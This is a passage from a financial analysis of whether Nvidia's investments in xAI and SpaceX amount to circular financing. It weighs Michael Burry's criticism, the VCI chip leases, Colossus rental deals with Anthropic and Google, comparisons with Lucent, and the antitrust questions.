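A later default would usually hurt the lenders less. If all of the $885 million that xAI paid in 2025 had gone to them, they would have been owed a little under $2.7 billion at the end of the year, and selling the chips at half price would just about have covered that. But some of the rent probably went to VCI's investors. The risk for everyone is that chip prices fall faster than the rent comes in. An xAI default would make that more likely, because it would probably come when demand for AI computing was weak, and VCI would be selling a very large number of identical chips at once.

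The guarantee may also be weaker than it sounds. According to the S-1, SpaceX "or one of its subsidiaries" guarantees the payments. The notes to the accounts name X.AI Corp. as the guarantor of the October lease, and it guaranteed only certain obligations. X.AI Corp. is part of the same AI business as the tenant, so whatever stopped xAI from paying the rent could well stop X.AI Corp. from honoring the guarantee. SpaceX itself had about $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026, according to The Primer Desk, and could easily cover a $2.7 billion loss. If X.AI Corp. is still the only guarantor of that lease, VCI's lenders and investors would depend on SpaceX to step in voluntarily.

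## Does Nvidia's money create its own sales?

Critics say Nvidia pays its customers to buy its chips. In what they call circular financing, Nvidia invests in an AI company, the company spends the money on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia counts the purchase as revenue. Fortune (2025) described the practice after Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI. The article added that vendor financing, in which a supplier funds its customers, exists to some degree in many industries.

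The charge that Nvidia's money creates its own sales mixes up three claims that need different evidence. Nvidia's investments might inflate its sales. They might also make it lose money as both a supplier and an investor if a customer fails. Or they might shut out rival chipmakers, which could be true even if every sale were sound.

### Burry's case and Nvidia's memo

The best-known critic of the xAI deal is Michael Burry, an investor who foresaw the 2008 housing crisis. In late May 2026 he called Nvidia's dealings with VCI, the company that leases chips to xAI, "fugazi", or fake (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Just Called Nvidia's SpaceX Chip Deal 'Fugazi'*). In Burry's account, Nvidia sold VCI the chips for $5.4 billion, booked the revenue at once and put $1.9 billion back into VCI. Neither Nvidia nor xAI has the chips on its balance sheet. Apollo, which made the loan, passes much of the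 risk to its insurance affiliate Athene, and so to retirees who buy Athene's annuities. The Deep Dive's *Burry Maps the Pipeline* describes the same chain.

Several of these details are wrong or doubtful. The leased equipment is on SpaceX's balance sheet, and Nvidia supplied only part of the $1.9 billion. The $5.4 billion also paid for server makers' parts and margins, so Nvidia's revenue from it was probably lower. As for the retirees, Burry's own figures imply that Athene has a portfolio of about $300 billion. If Athene held the entire $3.5 billion loan, the loan would make up a little over 1% of that portfolio.

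The core of the argument still holds, though, because Nvidia did put money into a company whose business was buying Nvidia chips. Burry, who doesn't allege fraud, compares Nvidia with Cisco, which sold real network equipment during the dot-com boom but whose shares still fell by more than 80%.

Nvidia had answered an earlier round of criticism in November 2025, in a seven-page memo to analysts. Zitron quotes the memo at length in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*. Nvidia wrote that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue" and that customers took 53 days on average to pay. It also wrote that it neither controls the companies it invests in nor provides most of their financing. Burry stood by his criticism, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025).

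Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was more positive about xAI, telling CNBC in October 2025 that his only regret was not having given Musk more money. Huang was describing xAI as a good investment, which is a fair reason to buy shares but doesn't explain where xAI then spends the money.

The memo's point about "most of the financing" is true of VCI, where Nvidia supplied at most 35%. But if Nvidia put $10 billion into xAI's $20 billion Series E two months later, as CNBC reported, it supplied half of that round.

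### How much of the revenue could be Nvidia's own money?

A company can inflate its sales by overpaying for a customer's shares. Suppose Nvidia pays $100 for shares worth $80, and the customer spends the $100 on chips. Nvidia has in effect sold the chips for $80, and US accounting rules require it to record that amount. There is little sign that Nvidia overpaid for xAI's shares, because Tesla and other outsiders bought shares in the same round.

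The more serious possibility is that Nvidia pays a fair price for the shares, but the customer could not have bought the chips without Nvidia's money. In that case, the size of the investment relative to Nvidia's revenue matters. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $177.8 billion for the first half of its fiscal 2027 (late January to July 26, 2026).

| | Amount | Compared with Nvidia's half-year revenue |
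|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's reported Series E investment | $10 billion | 5.6% |
| SpaceX's AI capital spending, January to June 2026 | About $23.5 billion | 13% |
| All of Nvidia's share purchases in its half-year | $42.4 billion | 24% |

If SpaceX had spent the entire $23.5 billion on Nvidia hardware, it would have supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue. The true share is lower, because the spending also covers buildings, power equipment and other companies' parts. The $23.5 billion may leave out equipment under the January and April leases with Valor. Adding roughly $10.7 billion for that equipment would raise the maximum share to 19%.

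Nvidia's half-year revenue grew by $87 billion from a year earlier. Even if xAI had spent all of Nvidia's $10 billion on Nvidia products, that would explain less than an eighth of the growth.

The same $10 billion looks large for xAI, since it equals 43% of SpaceX's AI capital spending for the half-year. The business was also burning cash, and SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). So in early 2026 Nvidia's money probably let xAI buy more chips, or buy them sooner, than it otherwise would have. That became much less likely after SpaceX raised $75 billion from its listing in June.

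These percentages are only rough limits. The periods don't match, and the Series E took place just before Nvidia's half-year began. Nobody outside the companies can trace the $10 billion to particular chips rather than to salaries or electricity.

Comparing cash can also understate the sales an investment makes possible, because raising equity lets a company borrow more. At VCI, each dollar of equity supported about $2.80 of equipment. At that ratio, $10 billion of equity would support $28 billion of purchases, more than SpaceX's AI capital spending for the half-year. There is no sign that xAI borrowed against the Series E in this way.

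The most worrying figure in the table is in the bottom row, which shows that Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in six months, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Not all of that money went to customers, but the argument that Nvidia is propping up its own sales is still much stronger for its investments as a whole than for its stake in xAI.

Nvidia's August 2026 accounts also weaken the memo's point about prompt payment. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at the end of July, or about 60 days of sales at that quarter's rate, up from about 45 days in April. The increase may reflect heavy shipments late in the quarter, and 60 days is far shorter than the years of credit typical of vendor financing. Another rise of that size would be harder to dismiss.

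Morningstar considered whether Nvidia could use its stakes in OpenAI and CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, to push unwanted GPUs onto them near the end of a quarter. Its analysts found this conceivable but doubted that it was happening with OpenAI, since such moves usually end badly for chipmakers. It seems even less likely at SpaceX, which Musk controls.

### Who pays to use Colossus?

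Nvidia and the other investors would have funded chip purchases that nobody needed if Colossus sat idle. But if customers pay to use the chips, Nvidia's investment mostly brought forward purchases that made sense anyway.

Customers do pay. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the two largest contracts together at about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
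| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million, from October 2026 |
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| End date | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Cancellation by either side | 90 days' notice | 90 days' notice, after December 31, 2026 |

The Anthropic terms come from SpaceX's S-1, which Willison (2026) quotes. The Next Web reported Google's fee and dates, and Particle News reported Google's exit terms. Google could also leave if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30, after a one-month grace period.

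The headline totals are nearly $45 billion for Anthropic and about $30 billion for Google, but the cancellation terms make the firm commitments much smaller. At any given time, SpaceX can count on only 90 days of Anthropic's payments, or about $3.75 billion at the full fee.

Even so, the fees are high compared with the price of the hardware. Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU. If each GPU cost $49,000, the rough estimate for VCI's chips, six months of fees would cover the purchase price, though not power, buildings or staff. Six months is about the shortest time Google could stay, if SpaceX delivered on schedule and Google gave notice at the start of January. Anthropic pays only about $3,800 a month per GPU, presumably because many of its chips are older Hoppers.

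Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, based on analysis by the research firm PitchBook, goes much further and estimates that SpaceX recovers its AI capital spending in under a month. That can't be right. PitchBook used a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from a draft of the S-1. This figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, since it works out to about $5,200 per GPU for the first cluster at Colossus 2.

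PitchBook argues more convincingly in the same piece that Anthropic, which competes with Grok, would hardly rent Grok's servers unless they were valuable in their own right. SpaceX's results support this. Its AI revenue was $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost all of it from renting out GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. It reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, which Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, credited to the computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor. Three months of Anthropic's full fee would be about half of that $7.6 billion.

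But Anthropic is not fully independent of Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Nvidia's money could therefore go to Anthropic, then to SpaceX, and back to Nvidia for more chips. The investment would cover up to eight months of Anthropic's SpaceX bill, or at most 22% of the fees over the full contract. The rest has to come from Anthropic's other investors or its customers, and only the customers' share is final demand.

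The same problem arises with Reflection, a smaller tenant and AI startup that Nvidia also backs. Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 for capacity at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

Google's deal to rent Nvidia chips is the best evidence that demand is real. Google pays from its own large profits and designs its own AI chips, so it would have little reason to rent Nvidia's unless it was short of capacity. Google's parent owns SpaceX shares and benefits if SpaceX does well, but Nvidia isn't funding Google. However, Google called the deal "bridge capacity", which suggests it may leave once its own data centers catch up.

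Anthropic and Google have rented about 435,000 GPUs from xAI. Colossus had roughly 780,000 in late September, if Musk's count for Colossus 2 is right, so other companies may be using more than half of a system that xAI built to train Grok. xAI may have bought more chips than Grok needed, partly with Nvidia's money, and a general shortage then let it rent out the surplus. Musk may equally have planned to do so from the start.

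### What Nvidia loses if a customer fails

Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) describes the second worry: everything is fine until one company has a problem, "in which case both of us have a problem".

Nvidia could absorb the loss from xAI alone. If its SpaceX shares became worthless and it lost the maximum on its infrastructure funds, it would lose about $22 billion, a third of one quarter's operating profit. Lost sales would do more damage over time. Assuming SpaceX spends its whole AI budget on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would lose $23.5 billion of sales every six months, which would cost it about $17.6 billion of gross profit at its 75% gross margin.

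The usual historical warning is Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers in the late 1990s. In 1998 it signed a $2 billion equipment and finance agreement with Winstar, a young company building a wireless network. Lucent booked sales as Winstar and others spent the loans, and recorded the loans as assets. According to Zitron, Lucent cut off the last $400 million of a $1 billion loan, Winstar missed $75 million of interest payments, and in April 2001 Winstar filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion.

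Lucent lost both Winstar's business and the money it had lent the company, and it had many other customers like Winstar. Its revenue fell 69%, from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

Nvidia can afford its investments far better than Lucent could afford its customer financing, which reached $8.1 billion, or about 20 months of profit at Lucent's best annual rate. Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth about $94 billion in July 2026, a little under six months of its profit, excluding gains on those stakes. But Nvidia doesn't look safer relative to sales, since its stakes equal about 26% of a year's revenue at the current rate, compared with about 21% for Lucent's financing.

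Lucent made loans, while Nvidia mostly buys shares. If a company goes bankrupt, lenders have a claim on what remains before shareholders do. But a startup doesn't have to make payments on shares, so Nvidia's investments are less likely than loans to cause a bankruptcy.

Guarantees are more dangerous than either, because they cost Nvidia nothing until the party it backs fails to pay. In its November 2025 memo, Nvidia cited a single guarantee with a maximum exposure of $860 million. By July 2026 it was negotiating to guarantee about $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data center in Ohio. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so the lenders would have relied on Nvidia's. The sum was larger than the $229 billion net worth on Nvidia's balance sheet.

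Nvidia's shares fell 5% in response, and Axios reported a record one-day jump in the price of insurance against Nvidia defaulting on its bonds. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* that Nvidia cut the proposed guarantee in August to under $120 billion, initially covering half of the project. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to investors' concerns about Nvidia's own risk.

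That episode is better evidence for the critics than anything in the xAI deals. Nvidia's investors evidently believed that a customer's failure could hurt it badly, and Nvidia gave way. But even the smaller guarantee would be about 50 times the most Nvidia could have lost on all its infrastructure funds in April. The xAI arrangement matters here mainly because it was an early, small version of what Nvidia has since tried on a far larger scale.

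The US Federal Reserve has raised the same concern. Its November 2026 financial stability report described GPU makers guaranteeing the resale value of chips that borrowers pledge as collateral, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, on the Chinese financial site Yicai. The makers often buy shares in the borrower as well. In a slump, their chip sales would fall, those shares would lose value, and they would have to pay out on their guarantees because used chips had become cheap. The Fed warned that companies may be more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported about $3 trillion of AI commitments that big technology companies do not carry as debt.

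### Do the investments shut out rivals?

Around the time of xAI's Series C, Bill Kovacic, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told the Financial Times that regulators would want to know whether a dominant company was buying stakes to get exclusivity. He added that investing in customers can also be beneficial. Nvidia replied that it competes and wins on merit, independent of its investments.

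AMD and Nvidia both invested in xAI's Series C. Nvidia then reportedly put $10 billion into the Series E, and seven months later Musk committed SpaceX to Nvidia alone. This order of events may suggest that Nvidia's investment helped win the commitment.

The case that Nvidia's investments created its sales to xAI is weaker over a longer period. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs about three months before the Series C closed, so xAI had chosen Nvidia before Nvidia's first known investment. By August 2026 SpaceX had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, an Nvidia network connecting them and engineers who knew Nvidia's software, so switching suppliers would have been expensive whether or not Nvidia owned shares. SpaceX also had enough cash by then not to need Nvidia's.

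None of this rules out influence. While GPUs are scarce, a buyer may worry about its place in the queue, and Nvidia wouldn't need to put a threat in writing. Better evidence would be a share agreement that required xAI to buy Nvidia chips, or a competitive AMD offer that xAI turned down because of Nvidia's financing, but no evidence of either has emerged.

VCI is a stronger example of the problem than the shares. xAI could have spent its Series E money on AMD chips, but VCI raised its money to buy Nvidia hardware. To win that order, AMD would have needed both a good chip and a partner willing to put up billions. Nvidia's plan to raise more than $500 billion with Apollo and other institutions could give it the same advantage with many more customers, and a smaller chipmaker might be unable to match that however good its products were.

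No antitrust authority appears to have challenged Nvidia's investment in xAI or SpaceX, and the Fed's report is only a warning. An investigator would learn more from the supply contracts and the chip financing terms than from Nvidia's small shareholding.
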